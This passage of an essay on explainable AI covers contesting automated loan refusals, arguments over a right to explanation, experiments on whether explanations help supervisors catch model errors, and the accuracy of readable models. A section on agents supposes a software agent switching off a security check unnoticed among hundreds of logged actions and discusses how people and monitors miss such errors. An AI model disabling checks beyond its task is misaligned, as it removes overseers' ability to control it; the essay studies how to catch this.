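That is a good reason to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The bound is the smaller of two shares, so it can never exceed one half and can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also doesn't depend on whether the bank's own model was in the majority or the minority. An applicant whom 90 of the 100 models would approve has a much better case than one whom only 10 would approve, yet the bound is 10 per cent for both. Even a unanimous decision can be wrong, because models trained on the same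 data can share its errors.

Disagreement between models shouldn't always favour the applicant either. If the bank approved everyone whom any model would approve, it would accept more risk, and training more models would raise that risk further. To be consistent, it would also have to doubt its approval of anyone whom another model would refuse. Where two people compete for one job, giving one the benefit of the doubt takes the job from the other. The argument for favouring the person is stronger when software flags a student for cheating, because a false accusation usually does more harm than a missed cheat.

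The bank already weighed the two kinds of error when it chose its limit. A $\tau$ of 0.9 makes sense if a default costs it nine times what it earns from a repaid loan. Without changing that limit, it can make the decision depend less on chance by averaging the models' estimates. If the 70 models that refuse the loan estimate the risk of default at 11 per cent and the other 30 estimate it at 6 per cent, the average is 9.5 per cent and the bank should approve the loan. If the other 30 estimate it at 9 per cent, the average is 10.4 per cent and the refusal stands. The applicant therefore needs to know the models' estimates as well as how many models refused.

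Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to report such disagreement in each case. This would do little to help the applicant assessed by logistic regression, because retraining that model on the same data normally gives the same weights. The bank would have to vary something else, such as which facts the model uses.

### Wrong data

An applicant can also show that the bank's file is wrong. If one of the three missed payments belongs to somebody else, the bank would still refuse the loan, because two exceed its limit. If two belong to somebody else, the refusal has no basis. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model.

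Their proof that such a refusal is wrong assumes that the model is right. They reply that a bank which denied this would be questioning the model it relies on. That is a fair answer to the bank, but it doesn't make the model right. If someone asked for 1,382 marks and a clerk entered 1,344, correcting the entry would turn the German tree's refusal into an approval, although a 38-mark difference should hardly matter. The applicant still has a strong claim, because the bank would have approved anyone else with the correct file. Because that claim rests on equal treatment, it holds even if the model is poor, which makes wrong data the most reliable of the three grounds.

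Of the grounds for contesting a decision, incorrect data also depends least on an explanation. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. They recommend asking applicants to confirm that their records are correct and up to date.

### Facts the model never considered

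Suppose instead that all three missed payments are genuine, but the applicant missed them while in hospital and has since gone back to work. If only 7 per cent of borrowers with that history default, the refusal was wrong given all the facts, even though the estimate of 20 per cent was right for the facts available to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues call such additional facts overruling evidence. They appeal to the philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and add a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

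The theorem's proof works for a limit of 0.5, but the result can fail for a higher one. Suppose 92 of 100 similar applicants would repay. With $\tau=0.9$, the bank approves them all and makes 8 errors. New evidence splits them into 50 people with a 96 per cent chance of repaying and 50 with an 88 per cent chance, so the bank refuses the second group.

| | Defaults among approved loans | Refused people who would have repaid | Errors | Cost, if a default counts nine times |
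|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new evidence | 8 | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| After the new evidence | 2 | 44 | 46 | 62 |

Errors increase from 8 to 46, but their cost falls. The bank still has a good reason to consider more evidence, though that evidence can hurt applicants as well as help them.

Applicants also choose what to send, so someone with a hospital letter and a redundancy notice may send only the letter. The bank probably has no statistics on borrowers who have been in hospital, so nobody would have the figure of 7 per cent, and a loan officer would have to judge how much the letter matters. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this usually becomes a negotiation in which the applicant has to do the explaining. They think such evidence matters most when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about the person.

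### Letting the applicant ask the questions

A decision can be accurate and still be unlawful or unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside complaints about unlawful or unfair decisions, but counterfactuals help most with these. Being told "You would have got an interview if you had been white" may be enough by itself for a person to demand a review.

Contesting a decision often takes more than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States. The employers used personality tests, and all of them rejected him. A friend told him he had got the lowest score, "red". Huang and Grote note that even if a better score would have got him an interview, Behm would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and had little bearing on the work.

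A single counterfactual can't rule out discrimination. A hiring model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a man from the same minority, but accept her if she were a white man. With $k$ characteristics that each have one alternative, there are $2^k-1$ combinations of changes to check, or 31 for five characteristics. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the one that reveals discrimination.

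Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the model several questions of their own choice. The number has to be limited, because someone could use the answers to many questions to reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. They also suggest having case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier disputes.

They illustrate the need for expertise with Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would have rated his risk lower if he weren't vegan, presumably because vegans more often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so this reason doesn't apply to him. He can argue this only if he knows why his diet raised his risk rating. Similarly, the applicant who was in hospital needs to know that the bank treats missed payments as a sign of lasting financial trouble.

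### The moral case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", by which she means their ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and have mistakes corrected. A right requires decision-makers to do something they might prefer not to, so she sets three conditions. The interest must be weighty and under threat, explanations must protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden of providing them must be tolerable. She thinks the interest is weighty in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders.

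She asks for the general rules and the reasons for them, not an account of each computation. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, the system would record 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when the person had no income and was entitled to benefits. Once the public knew the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without learning anything more about their own cases.

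Vredenburgh argues that people need to know why an employer thinks the test matters. Critics might reply that people only need evidence of wrongdoing, since Behm never received an explanation and his friend's remark was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and in her view most people in Behm's position wouldn't have recognised the score as evidence. She adds that people should have free experts to help them.

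Cordasco and Véliz agree that people are sometimes owed a detailed explanation, but deny that self-advocacy can support a general right to one. An explanation must be true and checkable to help with self-advocacy, and they argue that these requirements make decisions worse when decision-makers discover the criteria as they go. This objection is stronger for choosing an artistic director than for lending, where everyone knows beforehand what repayment means. Cordasco and Véliz would instead justify detailed explanations by legality, fairness and trust. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, appeal to decision-makers' duty to give each person proper consideration, which some uses of automated systems violate.

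### Objections to the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that opaque systems can satisfy such a right. It may be impossible to identify what made a difference to a decision. Even if a bank can say that a short loan history affected its decision, the applicant may want to know whether it counted as a sign of inexperience with credit or because long histories go with wealth. The applicant is then asking for reasons, and Taylor thinks asking a machine for its reasons makes no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained.

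For credit models, the first problem is smaller than she suggests, since the bank can change an input and rerun the model. Vredenburgh wants reasons from the bank, which chose the data and the limit. Taylor replies that institutions tend to keep their reasons secret too. But a law can require institutions to disclose them.

Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes. A review of outcomes can show that a lender or an exam board consistently favours the rich, whatever the cause. It will rarely help an applicant whose file contains another person's missed payments, because a single mistake won't show up in the statistics. She does not settle how well judging by outcomes can serve individuals.

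Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best means to its ends. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a right. Decisions based on wrong data partly support their view, because access to the file and a rerun are usually enough without an explanation. The Australian case supports Vredenburgh, because one rule produced many wrong notices and people needed to know the rule to dispute them. Nobody has counted how often each kind of case occurs.

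*All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people can contest a decision better if they learn why it is supposed to be correct rather than how the algorithm reached it. Yaojun's case supports this. But a bank could write a convincing justification for a refusal caused by a clerical error, so the applicant still needs to see the data.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

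Explanation requirements are often criticised for demanding more of AI than of human officials. Zerilli and co-authors, as summarised by Robinson (2024), argue that bias and motivated reasoning make human decisions at least as inscrutable as those of AI. A loan officer who writes "unstable employment" may really have disliked the applicant's accent, perhaps without knowing it. Taylor adds that a right to explanation would bring far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, though she accepts that this only raises the burden of proof. Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to single out automated decisions.

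Vredenburgh avoids most of this objection because her right to explanation also covers human bureaucracies. She opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man who never learns the charge. She also thinks the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict as for people, because software can produce explanations with little effort. That reason is too optimistic for complex models, because the weight an explanation gives each feature can change with the explanation method and the reference applicant.

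Pamuk gives three reasons why advice from an algorithm is more worrying than similar advice from an official. The person can't talk to the algorithm or plead their case, its advice is less likely to make intuitive sense, and people who follow the advice make the system's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. The first problem depends on how an institution uses the software. A bank could largely remove that problem by letting applicants speak to an officer who can overrule the model.

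A stricter standard for machines than for people is easier to defend where it requires something only a machine can provide. A bank can give its model the same file with a different age or ethnicity and compare the results, but a loan officer who has already seen the file can't decide it again as if for the first time.

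## Whether explanations help the people who supervise AI

A loan officer who can overrule the model protects an applicant only if the officer notices when the model is wrong. Rules on human oversight, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, mostly assume that explanations help with this. The officer reads why the model refused the loan, understands how it reached that result, spots the error and corrects the decision. The chance that all of this happens is

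$$P(\text{understands})\times P(\text{notices the error}\mid\text{understands})\times P(\text{corrects it}\mid\text{notices}).$$

If each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the officer corrects only about half of the errors, since $0.8^3\approx 0.51$. Officers also find some errors without an explanation, for instance by phoning the applicant's employer. Explanations should therefore be judged by whether supervisors catch more errors with them than without them.

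### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the formula and its weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and both versions almost always predicted the same price. Differences in people's judgement therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

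People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box, even though copying the model would have made them more accurate.

To test whether people noticed errors, the researchers used a flaw in the model. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone could work this out from the formula, yet the people who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave the same result.

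Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. When participants in the third experiment wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and again seeing the formula made no reliable difference. Giving such warnings in practice requires a program that recognises unusual cases, and it may miss the ones nobody thought of.

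The participants were laypeople working for a small fixed fee. The researchers used the formula's weights to design the misleading apartments, so the formula did help experts who were looking for faults and had time to study it. A bank's validators are in that position when they examine a model before its release, but a loan officer with forty files to review is more like the participants.

### Clinicians and a biased model

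In a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw patient records and chest X-rays, first without AI and then with a model's predictions for six patients. The researchers had biased the model for three of the six. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes one version that overestimated pneumonia in patients over 80 and another that overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had most influenced the model.

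Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Their accuracy with AI was as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good. The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and that gain may be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

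The heat maps did show the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So an explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help its reader. One likely reason is that a heat map shows which area influenced the model but not which feature of that area did. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the ribs may assume the model responded to the lung behind them.

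An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons also found little benefit from heat maps. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the surgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy when working alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Models that explain themselves in words

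A language model can put its reasons into sentences, which should be easier to judge than a coloured patch. The best evidence that this helps comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

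Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists followed the advice only partly support this conclusion.

| Share of cases in which radiologists followed the model | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
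| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those shown the list, but no more often than those given hardly any explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it at least as readily when the reasoning contained errors as when it didn't, which suggests that many didn't check the steps. Part of the gain may also come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it didn't. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but in cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

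The trial shows that the form of an explanation matters a great deal and that a good form can raise accuracy. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of laypeople reading radiology reports, found that explanations of wrong predictions sometimes led readers to the right answer even when their own first judgement had also been wrong, apparently by giving them a reason to think again. Neither result shows that explanations help supervisors catch errors reliably.

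### Trust and better decisions

People often like explanations that don't improve their decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants rated explanations in ordinary language as more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict. But they used wrong verdicts about as often with an explanation (32 to 39 per cent of cases) as without one (36 per cent). Participants who had an explanation also read less of the evidence. In the two groups that had one, 55 and 57 per cent opened every document the system had relied on, compared with 83 per cent of those without.

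Warren and colleagues define trust as a willingness to rely on a system, and reliance as what people actually do. In their study, participants who trusted the system more used its verdicts more and the evidence less. For a supervisor, the important thing is to rely on the system when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures failures of this kind as

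$$\text{false trust}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that people judged correct}}{\text{all answers that people judged correct}}.$$

Participants who saw a model's written reasoning accepted 64.5 per cent of its answers, and 41.9 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong. They therefore accepted a wrong answer in about 27 per cent of all cases. People also seem to judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning.

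More trust can still improve the average result if the system is usually right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right. Without explanations, a supervisor accepts 72 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the supervisor accepts 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The supervisor's mistakes fall from 21 to 14, so a study of average accuracy would report an improvement, even though the supervisor misses more of the model's errors. If the supervisor's job is to catch those errors, the explanations have made supervision worse.

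A hospital that cares only about average accuracy could conclude that it should follow the model without a supervisor, because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. But a model's rare errors may be much more serious than a doctor's, or may all fall on the same kind of patient, as in the biased model's treatment of people over 80.

### Automation bias and lost practice

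Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a rating for each of 50 mammograms, but had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

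An error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would accept, so these figures don't predict how often doctors go wrong in practice, but they show that expertise offers only partial protection. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. Complicated explanations may therefore increase deference, since they give the supervisor more to check.

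Automation can also erode operators' expertise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the hardest interventions. An operator who only watches a plant gets out of practice, but has to take over when the job requires more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. Monitoring is also difficult, because even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

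The same could happen at the bank. If the model decides the routine applications, the officers see only disputed and unusual ones. New officers never handle the hundreds of ordinary loans from which their older colleagues learned what a sound application looks like. They can learn from an explanation that the model gave the most weight to missed payments, but they need that experience to judge whether it should have.

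### Green's criticism and the replies to it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also concludes that the policies help governments justify using faulty algorithms, because having a person involved makes the algorithms look safe and gives officials someone to blame. He argues that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Marino, a computer scientist who writes about the AI Act, cites Green's work in calling people "underachievers" at overseeing AI.

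Defenders of human oversight can reply that the policies fail because organisations give supervisors too little training, time or authority, or give them explanations they can't use. The experiments support some of these reasons better than others.

Training people to use AI does not ensure that they catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the ones with error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

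Supervisors need time to check the AI's advice, but they don't always use it for that. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, and radiologists with the list of five still followed most of the wrong diagnoses. Similarly, participants in all these experiments had the authority to reject the AI's advice but often didn't use it. The pressure to agree is probably stronger at work, where an officer who wrongly overrules the model has to answer for it, while one who follows the model can cite the score as a defense.

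The evidence is stronger for help that people can check quickly. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others.

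Like the warning about the odd apartment, the lights show people which cases deserve a closer look, without explaining how ChatGPT reached its advice. But language models can share a mistake, in which case the light is green and the physician has even less reason to check. Easy access to evidence is another quick aid. When Warren and colleagues put the documents next to the verdict, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links, only 10 to 28 per cent did so.

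A legal duty to explain AI decisions may not help the people who supervise AI. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts on law, compliance and AI about the AI Act. Several feared that companies would supply superficial explanations just to meet the Act's vague requirements, and one said that tools like SHAP are too technical for most users. Eight people can't represent a whole industry, but their concern fits the experiments, in which a faithful explanation could satisfy a rule without making the supervisor better at finding errors.

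### Regulators' doubts about a human in the loop

Financial firms often name a "human in the loop", a person who checks each output, as their main safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates international financial regulation, considered this inadequate for generative AI. (One version of the article names IOSCO, the body for securities regulators, instead of the FSB.) The officials want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using AI. Companies had raised similar concerns with the Bank. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in February that established methods of validation and control were under strain as generative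 models and agents moved into core processes.

A manager who is responsible for the total number of wrong refusals has a reason to find out whether the loan officers' checks work, unlike an officer who is responsible for one file. Responsibility for the process doesn't catch errors by itself, though. The applicant still needs someone to look at the individual case, so a bank can't replace the loan officer with an accountable manager.

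In June, the FSB consulted on 12 proposed "sound practices", according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that the FSB distinguishes six forms of human oversight, from approval of every decision, through review of exceptions only, to high-level command. The practices also include kill switches and ways to contest a result. The FSB describes firms that give each AI agent its own identifier, require human approval before it deals with outside systems, and restrict its financial transactions. In July, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering automatic stops for AI trading. None of these measures requires a supervisor to understand how the model computes its output.

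### An agent that works faster than a person reads

Suppose the software agent takes 400 actions in ten minutes and logs 100 words on each. An engineer who reads 250 words a minute needs two hours and forty minutes to read the log. If the agent can send payments, most of them will have gone out before the engineer reads about them. Reading a random tenth of the entries takes 16 minutes, but if only one entry shows that the agent switched off a security check, the engineer has just a 10 per cent chance of seeing it.

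Engineers may also see that entry and miss its importance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people missed small but important errors in an agent's log. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others had evidence of the defect but misread it. Oversight in practice is probably no more thorough. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules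 of thumb instead of full review.

A second program can read the whole log in time, and the log often contains signs of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that 72 per cent contained earlier evidence against the error. In 88 per cent of those, or nearly two thirds of all the failed runs, no agent acted on it. A checking agent adds little if it has the same information as the worker, so it needs evidence of its own. For the payment software, it could send a test payment that the security check should block and see whether the payment goes through.

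The engineer can then concentrate on the few actions that nobody can undo, and the software should hold those until the engineer decides. For each one, the engineer needs the proposed change, the result of the test payment and enough time to look at both. The agent's explanation can suggest what to check, but approving an action because the explanation sounds sensible would repeat the radiologists' mistake.

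A company can measure whether explanations help a particular team supervise an agent. It can hide 20 known faults among the changes its engineers review and count how many they stop, once with the agent's explanations and once without. If they stop 8 of the 20 either way, the explanations aren't helping, and the company has to limit what the agent can do, assuming that more than half of such faults will get past its engineers.

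## What explanation requirements cost, and what could stand in for them

A bank that has to explain its loan refusals can avoid most of the trouble with post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. If so, the bank will have more defaults and will refuse some creditworthy applicants whom a more accurate model would have approved.

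### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She makes this claim mainly for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as income or missed payments. She argues that on such data, logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks.

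One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The CORELS algorithm found three rules that were about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if staff enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, the chance of at least one error in a file is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73 per cent.

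This is weak evidence about complex models because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The three rules show that a secret formula with 130 inputs predicted no better than a public one with three, but they don't show how a readable model compares with a neural network.

Her work on New York's electricity grid is closer to that question. She and her colleagues tried to predict failures from messy records, some from the 1890s, and the algorithms they compared differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The readable models let them find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

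*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on later events that no application form records, such as illness or job loss. This noise limits how accurate any model can be, and many different models come about equally close to the limit. Having so many good models produces predictive multiplicity, but it also makes it likely that some of them are simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree about five questions deep can often match a large ensemble of trees.

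Rudin's idea of a simple model is broader than logistic regression. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one curve for each feature and, for selected pairs of features, a chart of their joint effect. For the applicant whose low income and high debt led to a score of 580 instead of 700, an EBM could take off 40 points for income, 20 for debt and 60 for the combination. The bank could put those three figures in its letter. It wouldn't have to divide the 60 points between income and debt, as Shapley values do, because the model itself uses those three figures to compute the score.

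### How much accuracy readable models give up

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that they keep up to date, from 51 datasets selected out of 1,053. It rates methods with the Elo system from chess. If one method has a rating $d$ points above another, it should win on a share of datasets equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}} .$$

The ratings below come from a November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), and the formula gives the last column. The pretrained model ran with default settings, while the others were tuned and averaged over several versions.

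| Method | Can people read it? | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | No | 1,957 | 98% |
| LightGBM, an ensemble of trees | No | 1,411 | 71% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest, an ensemble of trees | No | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 988 | 18% |

The EBM beats one popular opaque method, usually loses to another and almost always loses to the newest. But Elo doesn't measure how large the wins are. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score between 0 and 1. An ensemble beat logistic regression by only 0.716 to 0.701 on one dataset and by 0.638 to 0.224 on another. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compares newer relatives of the EBM with opaque models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi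 and colleagues consider that study strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability.

The accuracy gap between models depends partly on how much the features interact. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that in predicting bicycle rentals, linear regression had an average error of 142, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with one curve per feature had 100, and an EBM that also modeled pairs of features had 49. In predicting diabetes, where interactions mattered little, logistic regression scored 0.825 and the EBM with pairs scored 0.831.

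Koike also doubts that people can read an EBM, because its charts are often too jagged to check against what experts know. His own method allows only smooth hills and valleys. Its error on the bicycle data was 66, lower than that of the single curves but higher than that of the jagged pairs, so the trade-off can return when people insist on charts they can interpret.

For lending, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which ensembles gained three to five points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. A three-point gain means the model ranks three more of every hundred such pairs correctly, which matters to a bank with a million customers. Logistic regression nevertheless remains the standard in regulated consumer lending.

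The newest opaque models weaken Rudin's argument. Tabular foundation models are pretrained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A bank can give such a model data on its past borrowers and a new applicant, and get a prediction without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The latest tabular foundation models had the best average results, with the largest gains where there were few borrowers or few defaults. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. That is no longer true of credit risk, although noise still limits how much any model can gain.

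A bank also might not get the benchmark's full gain, because TabArena leaves out data that change over time, and borrowers behave differently in a recession. A more interpretable model may provide some of the gain too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces a model's last step with a weighted average of past cases. On 55 datasets, this came within 0.12 percentage points of the accuracy of a comparable opaque version. An examiner can see how much weight each past borrower received, but an opaque network still determines which borrowers count as similar.

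Rudin's claim does not extend to images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to limit complex models, and Rudin agrees that they dominate these fields. Nobody has a readable model that can rewrite a payment component, so a company that wants a software agent has to accept an opaque one and control it by other means.

Rudin proposes that the law should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would make organisations report the accuracy of the best readable alternative. I think the weaker rule is better for lending, because banks and supervisors could keep arguing about whether models that differ by a fraction of a point perform "equally well". A published comparison would let a supervisor judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the opacity, and would force the bank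 to try a readable model first.

### Gaming, copying and leaked data

Applicants who know a rule can sometimes change what the bank measures without changing their risk. If a model counts the share of available credit in use, a customer can lower that share by getting a higher card limit, without repaying anything. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover describe a large case of such gaming in Colombia, which used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. After municipal officials received the formula, unusually many households scored just on the eligible side of the cutoff.

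Rudin replies that people can game a score mainly when its designers chose poor measures, since someone who improves a credit score should also become a better borrower. Paying bills on time does make someone a better borrower, but changing the card limit doesn't. Colombia's officials also had the whole formula and could influence the answers that went into it, but a loan applicant who learns that two missed payments decided the outcome can't delete them from the bank's records. Explanations are riskier in fraud detection, because a thief who learns which pattern raised the alarm can avoid it next time.

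Explanations can also help a competitor copy a model. A logistic regression with 20 inputs has 21 unknown numbers. Each exact score gives one equation, so 21 suitably varied applications reveal the whole model. If every explanation states exactly how strongly each input affects the log-odds, a single application reveals all 20 weights. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that, with this kind of explanation, the number of queries needed to copy a neural network with one hidden layer doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

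A bank can make its model harder to copy by rounding its figures and limiting how many applications each person can make. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets lets an authority see the exact weights without showing them to the applicant. An ordinary refusal letter with one counterfactual reveals far less than the explanations Milli and colleagues studied.

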